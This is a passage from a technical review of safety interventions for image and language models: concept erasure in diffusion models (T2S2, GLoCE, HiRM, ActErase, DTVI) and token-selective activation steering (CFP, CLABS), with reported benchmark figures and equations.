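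For a run of 50 steps, they recommend adding the direction from step 15. Starting before step 10 substantially changed the content of the picture, and starting after step 25 had little or no effect. More generally, they advise never starting later than two thirds of the way through, by which time the image has formed. In ANT's example pictures, 15 steps also worked best. This agreement is encouraging, but the two tests are not fully independent because both used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. Both also relied on visual inspection of a few images.

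The same starting step also had different effects on different images in this test. The researchers suggest that some prompts lie further from the safe region than others and so need a longer intervention. The context effects in the prompt-switching experiments suggest that the same kind of content may also settle at different times in different scenes. Either explanation would account for why no single starting step suits every prompt, which the tests of Dynamic Negative Guidance also suggested.

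### Adaptive schedules

An adaptive schedule waits for evidence from the picture itself. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, describe a method called T2S2, which looks for that evidence in the model's running estimate of the finished image. In a flow-matching model the estimate is simple to compute. If $z_t$ is the current latent, $t$ the share of noise remaining and $v$ the predicted velocity, the estimated clean latent is $z_t - t\,v$. T2S2 decodes this estimate into a picture and uses CLIP to compare it with each prohibited concept. It registers a violation when

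$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \cos(e_{\text{image}}, e_k) - 0.19\big) > 0$$

where each $e$ is a CLIP vector. A similarity of 0.23 to the word "nudity" triggers the safeguard, while 0.17 contributes nothing.

T2S2 runs the check at each of the first 10 of 28 steps (the first 36%) and stops generation at the first violation. It then makes a small correction to the encoded prompt, just enough, if possible, to bring the estimate at that step back under the threshold. Generation restarts from the same initial noise with the corrected prompt, and the cycle can repeat several times.

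In T2S2, only the trigger is tied to a particular denoising step. The corrected prompt applies to every step of the new run, including those earlier than the step where the violation appeared. T2S2 can therefore wait until a violation is visible and still influence the composition. In principle, this could help with the memorized images on which Detect-and-Guide failed because they settled within about five steps, though the paper does not test that case.

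On one set of attack prompts, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 72.8% of images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. T2S2 reduced this to 19.7% with up to three rounds of correction and to 5.4% with up to five. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the stronger setting reduced it from 44.8% to 6.1%. Correction mainly slows unsafe requests. As the researchers raised the limits on correction, the median time for attack prompts grew from 1.9 to 7.1 seconds, while the median for harmless prompts stayed at 1.8 to 1.9 seconds.

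Sakurai and colleagues also compared the adaptive trigger with fixed intervention steps, plotting detection rate against time taken for one set of attack prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found that the adaptive trigger gave a better balance between the two. This supports the claim that an adaptive trigger provides more safety per second of computation, but the comparison doesn't measure image quality.

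T2S2 does not check content that first appears after step 10, and the prompt-switching results suggest that some human attributes can still change at that point. Each new run normally checks the previous correction, but if T2S2 uses up all its rounds, it returns the last correction unchecked. Its checks are also only as accurate as CLIP. Sakurai and colleagues report that T2S2 can miss indirect attacks and can suppress harmless attributes when the correction is strong. As they added two cartoon characters and Picasso to the list of prohibited concepts, the detection rate for nudity rose from 23% to 34%.

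Example-Based Spatial Guidance and Dynamic Negative Guidance also adapt their timing, without restarting generation. This saves the computation of a second run, but the methods can't undo what earlier denoising steps have already determined about the image.

The table shows when these methods act. Its middle column gives the share of the run completed before each method first changes the image.

| Method | Run complete before it acts | What sets the timing |
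|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 0% | Strength recalculated at every step |
| T2S2 | 0%, after a restart | First violation seen in the first 36% of the run |
| Detect-and-Guide | 10% | Fixed, then wherever its mask finds nudity |
| ANT, trained for nudity | 14% | Fixed during training, with some effect on earlier steps |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 20% | Fixed |
| Safe direction added to the prompt | 28% | Fixed |
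| Example-Based Spatial Guidance | Varies | Similarity of the prompt's and the concept's effects |
| GuardPaint | All but the last two steps | Fixed, then an auditor's verdict |

### Acting early against seeing clearly

The Sammani experiments used prompt switching to edit pictures and measured how similar each edited picture stayed to the original, across 1,760 edits. Switching earlier made the edit more reliable but changed more of the picture. When the switch came at the point where a concept has a 30% chance of appearing, the CLIP similarity between the two pictures was 0.93. It fell to 0.89 at the 50% point, 0.84 at the 70% point and 0.77 at the 90% point.

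For editing, Sammani and colleagues recommend intervening at steps where the edit succeeds 50% to 70% of the time. Someone who wants an older face in a photograph can try again if the first attempt fails. But a safeguard that failed on three to five images in ten would be of little use, so it has to act earlier, which changes more of the picture.

Early detection is hard for a different reason, which is that a feature can be settled before it is visible. Style had to enter early in the prompt-switching tests, and ANT's switch for artistic styles comes after only three steps. Yet Concept Corrector treats a painter's style as something that its checks may find only late in the run. These results are compatible if the model fixes the style while the picture is still a blur and draws the brushwork much later, in which case a detector that relies on brushwork would find the style after the best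 time to change it. The tests also used different kinds of style, since Sammani and colleagues compared broad categories such as sketch and painting.

The information a safeguard needs depends on how it intervenes. T2S2 only needs to detect that prohibited content is forming, and a blurred estimate from the first third of the run is often enough for that. A method that edits a region also needs an outline, which kept improving until about the last fifth of the run in the SafeCtrl tests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, most of the useful time for changing attributes has passed by then. Region-based methods must therefore either use a rough mask in the middle of the run or repaint the content near the end, as GuardPaint does.

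The best time to intervene also depends on whether the correction acts on the prompt or on the image patches. In FLUX.1, attention to the prompt dominates for only about the first three of 28 steps, so a prompt correction that started 30% of the way through would miss the steps when the text has the most influence. It might still work, because new prompts could add accessories to pictures in Stable Diffusion 3.5, another diffusion transformer, almost halfway through the run. But a late correction in such models probably has a better chance of working if it acts directly on the image patches.

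## Can an edit to weights or layers be kept local?

A developer who edits a model's weights gives up most control over timing, as the ANT experiments showed. The edit may still be local in other ways. Papers use "local" both for edits that change few of the model's parameters and for edits that change few of its outputs, and an edit can have either property without the other.

### Few parameters or few outputs

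In a layer with two inputs and two outputs that passes its input through unchanged, an unwanted concept might be represented as (0.6, 0.8) and a harmless one as (0.8, −0.6). Setting the top-left weight to zero changes only one of the four weights. The unwanted input then becomes (0, 0.8) and the harmless one (0, −0.6), so the edit weakens the harmless concept more than its target.

Now change all four weights instead, by

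$$\Delta W = -\begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

The output is (0, 0) for the unwanted input and identical to the input for the harmless one. The edit that changes every weight has more local effects than the other edit.

The example is easy because the two inputs are at right angles. Two celebrities' faces share most of their features, so a linear edit that removes one face usually disturbs the other. One remedy is to add a gate that applies the edit only where the target appears.

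### GLoCE replaces the target's features

GLoCE (gated low-rank adaptation for concept erasure) takes this approach. Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, leave the original weights alone and insert a small module after layers of the denoiser. At each image position, the module takes the layer's output $X$, a vector of several hundred numbers, and returns

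$$f(X) = \big(1 - s(X)\big)\,X + s(X)\,\big(PX + b\big)$$

where $s(X)$ is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. The matrix and the bias are

$$P = \eta\, V_{\text{map}}V_{\text{map}}^{\top}\big(I - V_{\text{tar}}V_{\text{tar}}^{\top}\big), \qquad b = \eta\,\mu_{\text{map}} - P\mu_{\text{tar}}$$

Computing these values requires no training. To erase Elon Musk, the operator generates three images of him and three of each replacement concept, and records the layer's outputs at every position during steps 10 to 20. This yields thousands of vectors per concept, whose averages are $\mu_{\text{tar}}$ for the target and $\mu_{\text{map}}$ for the replacement. The columns of $V_{\text{tar}}$ are the 16 directions in which the target's vectors vary most, and $V_{\text{map}}$ holds the top two for the replacement. So few directions suffice because most of the variation lies along them. The procedure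 takes about two minutes per concept.

Substituting $b$ makes the update easier to read:

$$PX + b = \eta\left[\mu_{\text{map}} + V_{\text{map}}V_{\text{map}}^{\top}\big(I - V_{\text{tar}}V_{\text{tar}}^{\top}\big)(X - \mu_{\text{tar}})\right]$$

The module subtracts the target's average and deletes the target's 16 main directions. It keeps only what lies along the replacement's two directions, adds the replacement's average and multiplies the result by $\eta$. In a layer with 640 numbers per position, this leaves very little of the original vector, so where the gate is open, GLoCE mostly replaces the features instead of trimming them. An ablation supports this reading. With 50 celebrities erased, a version that kept only the bias and the gate left 3.0% of the targets recognizable, compared with 1.2% for the full method.

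The choice of replacement matters. Mapping each celebrity to "a person" left 9.7% of the targets recognizable, so Lee, Lim and Chun map each target to three celebrities unlike them. They replace nudity with "black modest clothes".

### What the gate measures

The gate is

$$s(X) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big(\lVert V^{\top}(X - \beta)\rVert^2 - \gamma\big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For celebrities, $\beta$ is the average vector for the phrase "a celebrity", and $V$ is the single direction along which the target differs most from that average. The squared term therefore measures how far a position lies from a generic celebrity, in the direction typical of this one.

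To set the threshold $\gamma$, the operator generates images of three similar celebrities, called anchors, and records the highest score at any position in each image. The threshold is the mean of these maxima plus 2.5 times their variance. The slope $\alpha$ is so steep that a score 0.0025 above the threshold gives a gate of 0.99, and a score 0.0025 below it gives 0.01.

Suppose the threshold is 4. A position on Musk's face with a score of 6 gets a gate of practically 1, so the module replaces its features. A position on the face of the person beside him with a score of 1 gets a gate of practically 0, so the module leaves its vector unchanged, $f(X) = X$. Later layers can still change such positions indirectly.

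The gate uses the image features directly, without the prompt or an attention map. Lee, Lim and Chun found that it worked best with one direction, and that with 16 directions, 14.8% of the targets stayed recognizable. Extra directions also increase the anchors' scores, which raises the threshold and makes the gate miss more of the target.

### Tests with two people in one picture

Most erasure tests put the target and the concepts to be preserved in separate prompts. Lee, Lim and Chun put both in the same prompt, such as "a portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried". They kept only prompts for which a celebrity detector identified both people with near certainty in the original model's image. The table shows how often the detector still recognized each person after erasure, in 150 prompts for Musk and 600 for the set of 50 celebrities.

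| Method | Musk recognized | Person beside him recognized | 50 erased: targets recognized | 50 erased: others recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 26.7% | 57.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| ESD-u | 0.7% | 39.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| MACE | 0.0% | 70.7% | 9.5% | 81.8% |
| GLoCE | 0.7% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 95.2% |

ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, yet after it erased 50 celebrities, the other person was recognizable in just 13% of pictures. GLoCE is smaller still, adding about 100,000 parameters per celebrity, or 0.011% of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its gate, not its small size, makes it local, since an otherwise identical module without the gate left the other person recognizable in only 74.8% of pictures.

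A stricter gate preserves the other person better but removes the target less reliably. Lowering the multiplier on the variance from 2.5 to 0.5 opened the gate more often and reduced recognition of the other person to 80.2%. Raising it to 5 increased recognition of the other person to 97.8% but left 6.5% of the targets recognizable.

These tests are narrow because a face detector doesn't measure changes to the background or clothes. GLoCE's advantage was smaller for objects. When the researchers erased "dog" from scenes that also contained another object, a classifier recognized the other object in 92.4% of pictures with GLoCE and 90.7% with ESD, though ESD also left dogs in more pictures. The gate probably helps most when the target and its neighbour look alike.

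On I2P, GLoCE cut nudity detections from 743 to 8, while ANT cut them from 743 to 23. Lee, Lim and Chun got GLoCE's result by setting $\eta$ to 5, which inserts the replacement features at five times their normal size. They acknowledge that this stronger setting makes images match their prompts less well, but with $\eta$ at 1, 77 detections remained. No prompt from one published attack set produced nudity with GLoCE, but attacks that adapt their prompts to each safeguard succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 67% against MACE.

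*GRACE* uses a gate that does not depend on the overall size of the features. For each layer it computes the share of the feature vector's length that lies within the concept's main directions:

$$E = \frac{\lVert V^{\top}h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad \text{threshold} = \sqrt{K/C} + \delta$$

Here $K$ is the number of directions and $C$ is the length of the vector. A random vector would have a share of about $\sqrt{K/C}$, or 0.16 for 16 directions out of 640, so the gate opens only when the concept is present more strongly than expected by chance. A second gate keeps the correction weak in the early steps.

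### Editing the first block of the text encoder

Other methods choose a layer to edit on the evidence of causal tracing. In such an experiment, researchers damage the model's representation of a prompt, then restore the original activations of one layer and see whether the right image comes back. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, traced CLIP's text encoder this way. Restoring the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, usually recovered an image faithful to the caption. Restoring the layers they numbered 4 and 5 did not. (Whether tracing predicts where an edit will work is a separate question.)

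The editing method Diff-QuickFix uses a direct formula to change one matrix in the first block, so that "Van Gogh", for example, leads to the representation of "painting". Lee and colleagues, who developed HiRM (a different Lee from GLoCE's), tested the method on nudity. The share of images with nudity fell from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP score on harmless captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273, so editing that one matrix also changed pictures of ordinary scenes.

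HiRM (high-level representation misdirection) also changes only the first of the encoder's 12 blocks. It trains that block's weights $\theta_1$ on prompts that contain the unwanted concept, to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t - c\,r_t\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ is the last block's output at token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, $r_t$ is a random direction and $c$ is a strength, set to 500. The other 11 blocks stay frozen. The first block therefore learns to send forward whatever makes the last block's output meaningless for these prompts.

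A second version replaces the random direction with a meaningful one. For a style or an object, this is the representation of another concept, usually a broader category. For nudity, it is the representation of a nude prompt minus the typical difference between the representations of prompts with and without nudity. Neither version trains on harmless prompts, so the loss does not directly preserve the model's behavior on them.

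The table compares edits whose training targets the outputs of different layers. Every edit changes the same weights, those of the first block. Nudity is the share of images flagged on 931 I2P prompts, and the last column is the CLIP score on 1,000 harmless captions, multiplied by 100.

| Output that the training aims at | Nudity | CLIP score on harmless captions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.8% | 31.0 |
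| Block 1, feed-forward | 0.8% | 18.7 |
| Block 2, attention | 3.7% | 25.8 |
| Block 4, attention | 3.8% | 27.5 |
| Block 10, attention | 4.4% | 30.1 |
| Block 12, attention | 2.5% | 30.1 |
| Block 12, feed-forward | 13.1% | 30.0 |

The same weights change each time, but the side effects range from severe to slight. Targeting a late block consistently preserved image quality. Its effect on erasure was less consistent, since two outputs of the same last block gave 2.5% and 13.1%. Changing only the random seed moved the 2.5% figure between 2.0% and 3.3%, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

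HiRM is still a whole-model edit, because the block it changes processes every prompt. Lee and colleagues combined a HiRM nudity edit with a denoiser that SPEED had edited to forget 50 celebrities. Accuracy on the celebrities that the model was meant to keep fell from 88.5% to 79.3%, although the added edit did not target celebrities. Lee and colleagues describe this as a marginal compromise, but it is a sizeable side effect for an edit to a single block.

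HiRM did better in tests that search an edited model for traces of erased objects and styles. Its meaningful-direction version limited recovery of them to 9.4% in one search and 7.0% in another, and its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 81.1%. STEREO limited recovery to 3.2% and 1.1% but damaged unrelated concepts much more.

### ActErase overwrites selected activations

A method can also leave all the weights unchanged and change the activations while the model runs. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between attention operations.

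To prepare, they have a language model write ten prompts that contain the concept, along with a safe rewrite of each. They run the generator on both kinds of prompt and score the importance of each activation from its size and the weights it feeds. The mask $M$ then selects the activations that matter in the safe run but matter more in the unsafe one:

$$M = \big(I_{\text{safe}} \ge \tau\big) \wedge \big(I_{\text{safe}} < I_{\text{unsafe}}\big), \qquad x' = M \odot \bar{x}_{\text{safe}} + (1 - M)\odot x$$

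Here $\bar{x}_{\text{safe}}$ is the average activation over the safe run. If the mask selects the second of three activations, and its safe average is 0.2, then (0.9, 1.4, 0.3) becomes (0.9, 0.2, 0.3).

Unlike GLoCE, ActErase has no gate that responds to content. Its mask and averages are prepared before the user enters a prompt, and the sampler applies them at every step of every run. Sun and colleagues describe the masked parts as spatial regions, but a mask made in advance cannot adjust to where a figure appears in a new image.

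On I2P, ActErase reduced nudity detections from 665 to 6 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Applying the same procedure in the cross-attention layers left 206 detections. On harmless captions, FID barely changed, from 17.00 to 16.65, and the CLIP score fell from 31.4 to 30.4.

These results depend on replacing very few activations. Without a mask, nudity disappeared but FID rose to 84.57. According to the formula, a higher $\tau$ should select fewer activations, but Sun and colleagues report that it selects more, so in practice $\tau$ probably sets the share to replace. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 for nudity increased FID from 16.65 to 36.73, but erasing Van Gogh's style at 0.02 gave an FID of 15.84. The damage therefore depends on which activations the mask selects as well as how many.

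A model can also keep a good FID even when an edit damages particular concepts. Recognition of nine other objects fell to 39% of its original level after Sun and colleagues erased "cassette player", and to 84% after they erased "garbage truck". When they erased several kinds of unsafe content at once, the model almost stopped generating people. They suggest that combining the masks changed so many activations that it removed the broader concept of a human.

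### DTVI uses a direction for every step and layer

ActErase averages over the whole run, so it inserts the same values when the latent is nearly pure noise and when the picture is almost finished. DTVI (dual-stage textual and visual intervention) instead stores a separate direction for each step and layer. Tan, Wang and Wang (2026), in *DTVI*, compute it from pairs of prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman, naked". For each category of harm $c$, denoising step $t$ and cross-attention layer $l$, they average the layer's output over the unsafe prompts, subtract the average over the safe ones, and scale the difference to length 1. During generation, the layer's output $h$ becomes

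$$\tilde h^{t,l} = h^{t,l} - \sum_{c} \max\!\big(0,\ \beta\,\langle h^{t,l}, v_c^{t,l}\rangle\big)\, v_c^{t,l}$$

The product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the output points in the unsafe direction. If it is negative, the method does nothing for that category. If it is 0.3, the paper's setting of $\beta = 2$ subtracts 0.6 times the direction, so the product becomes −0.3. For a single category, this setting therefore reverses the unsafe component, while $\beta = 1$ would remove it. Tan and colleagues took the value 2 from *CASteer* (2025), an earlier method that steers cross-attention layers.

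DTVI also edits the encoded prompt before generation starts. Because the encoder spreads meaning across tokens, DTVI removes the part of every token that lies along each category's unsafe direction, then shifts the whole prompt away from typical unsafe prompts. It caps the total change at 10% of the size of the encoded prompt.

The table shows how much each stage contributes. The first result is the average reduction in unsafe images across three sets of sexual prompts, two of which consist of attack prompts. FID compares images generated from harmless captions with the unprotected model's images.

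| Version | Reduction in unsafe images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Text stage only | 54.2% | 19.30 |
| Visual stage only | 77.6% | 12.66 |
| Both | 93.0% | 20.54 |

The visual stage removed more unsafe content than the text stage and changed harmless images less. Both stages run on every prompt, and the visual gate opens for any positive alignment. As a result, many harmless images also change. GLoCE's threshold is stricter because it comes from images of similar but permitted concepts.

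Tan and colleagues compared DTVI with SafeRedir, which acts only when it judges a prompt unsafe. SafeRedir had an FID of 4.43 and reduced unsafe images by 89% on four sets of sexual prompts, while DTVI reduced them by 94%. They chose to act on every prompt because a selective method gives no protection when its detector misses an unsafe one.

### What to store and what survives release

| Method | What the operator stores | Where the change sits | Diffusion transformer tested |
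|---|---|---|---|
| GLoCE | About 100,000 numbers per concept | Module added to the denoiser | Stable Diffusion 3 |
| HiRM | One edited block | Text encoder's weights | FLUX.1-dev |
| ActErase | A mask and average activations for each feed-forward layer | Code that runs the model | Stable Diffusion 3 |
| DTVI | A direction for each step, layer and category, plus the text directions | Code that runs the model | None in the main tests |

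DTVI uses a separate direction for each denoising step, cross-attention layer and category. A 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 16 cross-attention layers, therefore needs 50 × 16 × 7 = 5,600 vectors to cover seven categories. A run with a different number of steps would probably need new vectors.

Of the four methods, only HiRM stores its change in the model's ordinary weights, so any copy of the edited model includes the change. But the denoiser can still generate the concept, and the protection lasts only while the edited text encoder stays in place.

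Lee, Lim and Chun criticize filters and guidance because users can switch them off, but a user with the code could also remove their GLoCE module. Without the gate, $PX + b$ is a linear operation that a developer could merge into the weights of a preceding linear layer. The gate keeps the edit local, but it also makes the operation nonlinear, so the module has to stay separate from the original weights.

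### Moving from U-Nets to transformers

U-Net methods have to be adapted for diffusion transformers, but some structure may carry over. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), swapping the value vectors of two prompts in attention turned a cat into a dog, while swapping the keys changed little. This suggests that an edit to the values can still target what a transformer generates.

GLoCE and ActErase need new measurements for each model, because their directions and masks describe one model's activations. *GRACE* also estimates its directions and trains its modules separately for each model. With new measurements, GLoCE worked on Stable Diffusion 3, but less well than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After it erased Barack Obama on Stable Diffusion 3, the detector still recognized him in 9.6% of pictures and recognized the person beside him in 75.9%. For the four celebrities erased one at a time on Stable Diffusion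 1.4, these figures were at most 2% and at least 94%.

ActErase cut the share of Stable Diffusion 3 images containing nudity from 7.14% to 0.34%, with almost no change in CLIP score. Its side effects are hard to judge because the unprotected model already had an FID of 71.38 in this test, far worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5's. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports strong erasure of objects, styles and celebrities on FLUX.1-dev, so edits to transformers can also erase concepts other than nudity.

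HiRM can be applied to a new model without new measurements if that model uses the same text encoder. Lee and colleagues put their edited CLIP encoder into FLUX.1-dev with no further training. On one set of attack prompts, the share of images with nudity fell from 88.4% to 37.9%, and the CLIP score on harmless captions did not change. The same method had reduced that share to zero on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It was probably less effective on FLUX because FLUX also encodes the prompt with T5, which HiRM does not edit. EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX and edits the denoiser, reduced the share to 29.5% on its own and to 3.2% when combined with HiRM.

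## Which tokens should be steered in a language model?

In an image model, a later denoising step can still correct what an earlier one missed. An ordinary language model generates tokens one at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations while it runs, therefore can't change a token once it has been generated. Most steering methods steer every token, which changes the model's behaviour but also makes the text worse.

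### Why steering every token costs fluency

Steering adds $m_t\,\alpha\,v$ to the activation $h_t$ of token $t$, usually at a single middle layer, where $m_t$ is a gate, $\alpha$ is the strength and $v$ is the direction. In full steering, $m_t$ is 1 for every token. Each addition moves the activation away from the values that later layers were trained on. Those layers still work after a small displacement, but the displacements add up over a long text because each new token depends on the steered activations of the tokens before it.

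Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, measured the side effects of steering Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, away from toxic language while it answered ordinary instructions. Without steering, the answers had a perplexity of 23.0. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and 23 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens. Steering every token raised perplexity to 41.2 and increased the share of three-word sequences that recurred from 1% to 9%.

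Steering would reduce fluency even more without the three corrections that the researchers apply in all their tests. They restore each steered activation to its original length, limit how far it extends along the steering direction, and penalize tokens that the model has already used. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same group, removing these corrections raised perplexity from roughly 30 to 82.

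Many tokens are already consistent with the target behaviour, so steering them shifts their activations for little benefit. A method that skipped them might keep most of the steering effect and more of the fluency. It would have to choose which tokens to steer within an intervention budget, the fraction $p$ of tokens that it may steer.

### Steering a random half

The simplest way to steer only some tokens is to choose them at random. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi and colleagues steer each token with probability $p$, regardless of what the token is or its position. They get the steering direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many rarely active features, which are often interpretable. They find the ten features that are most active on toxic text compared with neutral text, and add up their directions. To test for toxicity, they have the model continue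 highly toxic prompts and score the continuations with a classifier. In two further tests, they steer neutral prompts towards fear or sadness.

On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Steering emotions required more tokens, with about 70% of them giving over 75% of the full effect.

The paper gives more detail for Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how much the average toxicity score fell and the average probability of fear rose, both measured by classifiers on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows are for a variant that steers about nine in ten outputs, and only at the opening.

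| Tokens steered | Share of all tokens | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random | 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| Random | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Steering a random tenth of the tokens gave 46% of the toxicity reduction in the 87% row, but only 5% of the rise in fear. This may be because avoiding a few crude words early on makes the rest of a continuation milder, whereas a neutral text has to be steered repeatedly before it becomes frightening.

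Eshraghi and colleagues used the strength they had set for full steering in all these tests, so the sparse versions did not steer each token more strongly. When they searched for the best strength at each fraction of steered tokens, it rose as the fraction fell. They plotted this for fear, and the trend may differ for toxicity. Within limits, a method can therefore trade the number of steered tokens against the strength of steering per token.

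Both results weaken claims that particular tokens are special. Suppose a method steers the half of the tokens that it ranks as most important and keeps 95% of the effect. Steering a random half works as well for toxicity on Llama, so this result would not show that the ranking is useful there. A comparison also misleads if the selective method steers more strongly than its competitor. To show that certain tokens matter, researchers have to beat random selection with the same number of tokens and the same strength, preferably when steering few tokens, since random selection performs poorly there.

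The rows for opening tokens come closer to such a test. The paper reports that random steering beats steering the opening in its main comparison, but both use the same nominal $p$, which gives the opening variant far fewer tokens. With similar numbers of tokens, steering the first 32 reduced toxicity by 0.230 and steering a random 29% reduced it by 0.193. Extending the window to 64 tokens nearly doubled the rise in fear but barely reduced toxicity further. The results vary by about 0.03, so the advantage of steering the opening is tentative. At lower values of $p$, the opening variant also did worse because it left most outputs entirely unsteered.

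### Two gates that choose by need

*Right Token, Right Time* contains the stricter comparison. Eshraghi and colleagues hold the direction, layer, strength and budget fixed and vary only which tokens each method steers. They introduce two gates, both based on how well the current activation matches the desired behaviour:

$$s_t = \langle h_t, u\rangle, \qquad u = \mathrm{sign}(\alpha)\,v$$

For toxicity, $v$ points towards toxic text and $\alpha$ is negative, so $u$ points away from toxicity and a higher $s_t$ means a better match.

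The first gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers the tokens with the lowest scores:

$$m_t = 1 \ \text{ if } s_t \le \tau, \qquad m_t = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The researchers adjust the threshold $\tau$ on separate prompts until the gate steers the intended fraction of tokens. They do this with steering on, because steering a token raises the scores of later tokens and so changes how often the gate opens.

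CFP has no memory. It treats a single low score in an otherwise harmless sentence like a low score in a passage that has been turning toxic for some time. The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also takes recent tokens into account. It first rescales the score to $\hat s_t$, which counts standard deviations from the average, and compares it with a target $s^*$:

$$e_t = s^* - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta\, e_t$$

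$$p_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t;\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The current shortfall is $e_t$, and $\bar e_t$ is a running average weighted mostly toward roughly the last five tokens. CLABS steers the token with probability $p_t$. The constant $p_0$ keeps the overall rate within the budget. In the experiments, $s^*$ is 0.75, $\kappa_p$ is 1, and both $\kappa_i$ and $\beta$ are 0.2.

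Suppose $p_0$ is −0.4 and the current token scores 0.25, so the shortfall is 0.5. If the earlier text was on target, with a previous average of 0, the new average is 0.1 and the probability of steering is −0.4 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.12. If the previous average was 1.0, the new average is 0.9 and the probability is −0.4 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.28. The same token is more than twice as likely to be steered when it follows off-target text, while CFP would make the same decision in both cases.

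A gate that reacts to its own effects could overshoot and swing between too much steering and too little. The researchers analyse this with a linear model in which a fraction $\phi$ of one token's score carries over to the next, and steering a token raises the next score by $g$. In that model CLABS settles down if

$$0 \le a < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+a)}{\beta}, \qquad a = \phi - g\kappa_p$$

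With $\kappa_p = 1$, the first condition requires $g$ to be no larger than $\phi$, so one push must not shift the next score by more than the fraction that carries over. The second condition is easy to meet with these settings because its upper limit is at least 9. The memory term narrows the remaining gap between the average score and the target but never closes it. Real text generation isn't linear, and the researchers don't claim the guarantee extends to it.

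### What the choice of tokens gains

The tests cover toxicity, fear and sadness on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In all six combinations of model and target, CFP and CLABS changed the model's behaviour more than any other gate with the same budget. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of choosing tokens at random. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, since gates that can steer nearly all tokens steer mostly the same ones. When steering about half the tokens, CLABS reached 89–92% of the full effect on fear and sadness.

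The table shows how good Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions are when the model is steered against toxicity. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

| Method | Tokens steered | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5-mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 23.0 | – | – |
| Full steering | 100% | 41.2 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
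| Random | 50% | 30.2 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| CFP | 50% | 24.5 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| CLABS | 50% | 23.9 | 56.2 | 55.6 |

Random steering and CLABS act on the same number of tokens with the same strength, but random steering raises perplexity by 7.2 and CLABS by 0.9. The choice of tokens therefore affects fluency as well as behaviour. A plausible explanation is that steering a token with a low score brings its activation back towards normal values, while steering one with a high score moves it beyond them.

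The win rates above 50 are odd, because there is no obvious reason why steering against toxicity would improve an answer about how US states got their names. Both models are base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so their unsteered answers were often poor. When the researchers steered Gemma towards fear, most win rates fell below 50, although CFP and CLABS kept the text more fluent than random steering did.

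Most of the benefit of CLABS seems to come from checking the current token. In a test on Gemma that steered half the tokens and limited outputs to 64 tokens, random steering reduced toxicity by 0.12, CLABS without memory by 0.21, and full CLABS by 0.24. The difference between the two CLABS versions was not much larger than the variation between runs.

This twofold gap between random choice and CLABS is hard to reconcile with *A Coin Flip Per Token*, where steering a random half of the tokens in the same model achieved 90% of the effect of steering 87% of them. The two papers use different outputs, layers of activations and examples for finding the direction. These details evidently affect how much it helps to choose tokens carefully.

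The scope is also narrow. Both models are small by current standards, and classifiers can score all three behaviours from short stretches of text. Nobody in these two studies tested chat models, refusals or dangerous instructions, where a response can be harmful even though every sentence in it is polite. (A later section takes up harm that is spread across a whole text.)

### Triggers instead of budgets

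A fixed budget is useful for comparing methods but poorly suited to a safeguard, because an operator would prefer to steer nothing in a harmless conversation and as much as necessary in a harmful one. Conditional methods work this way, steering only when they detect a particular signal.

Conditional activation steering intervenes only when a condition is met, so an operator can have a model refuse some requests and leave others alone. According to Eshraghi and colleagues, *Breaking Bad Tokens*, by Goyal and colleagues, steers only at tokens that activate toxicity features in a sparse autoencoder. CFP uses a version of this rule with the threshold set to meet a budget, so its results suggest that the toxicity features identify useful tokens to steer.

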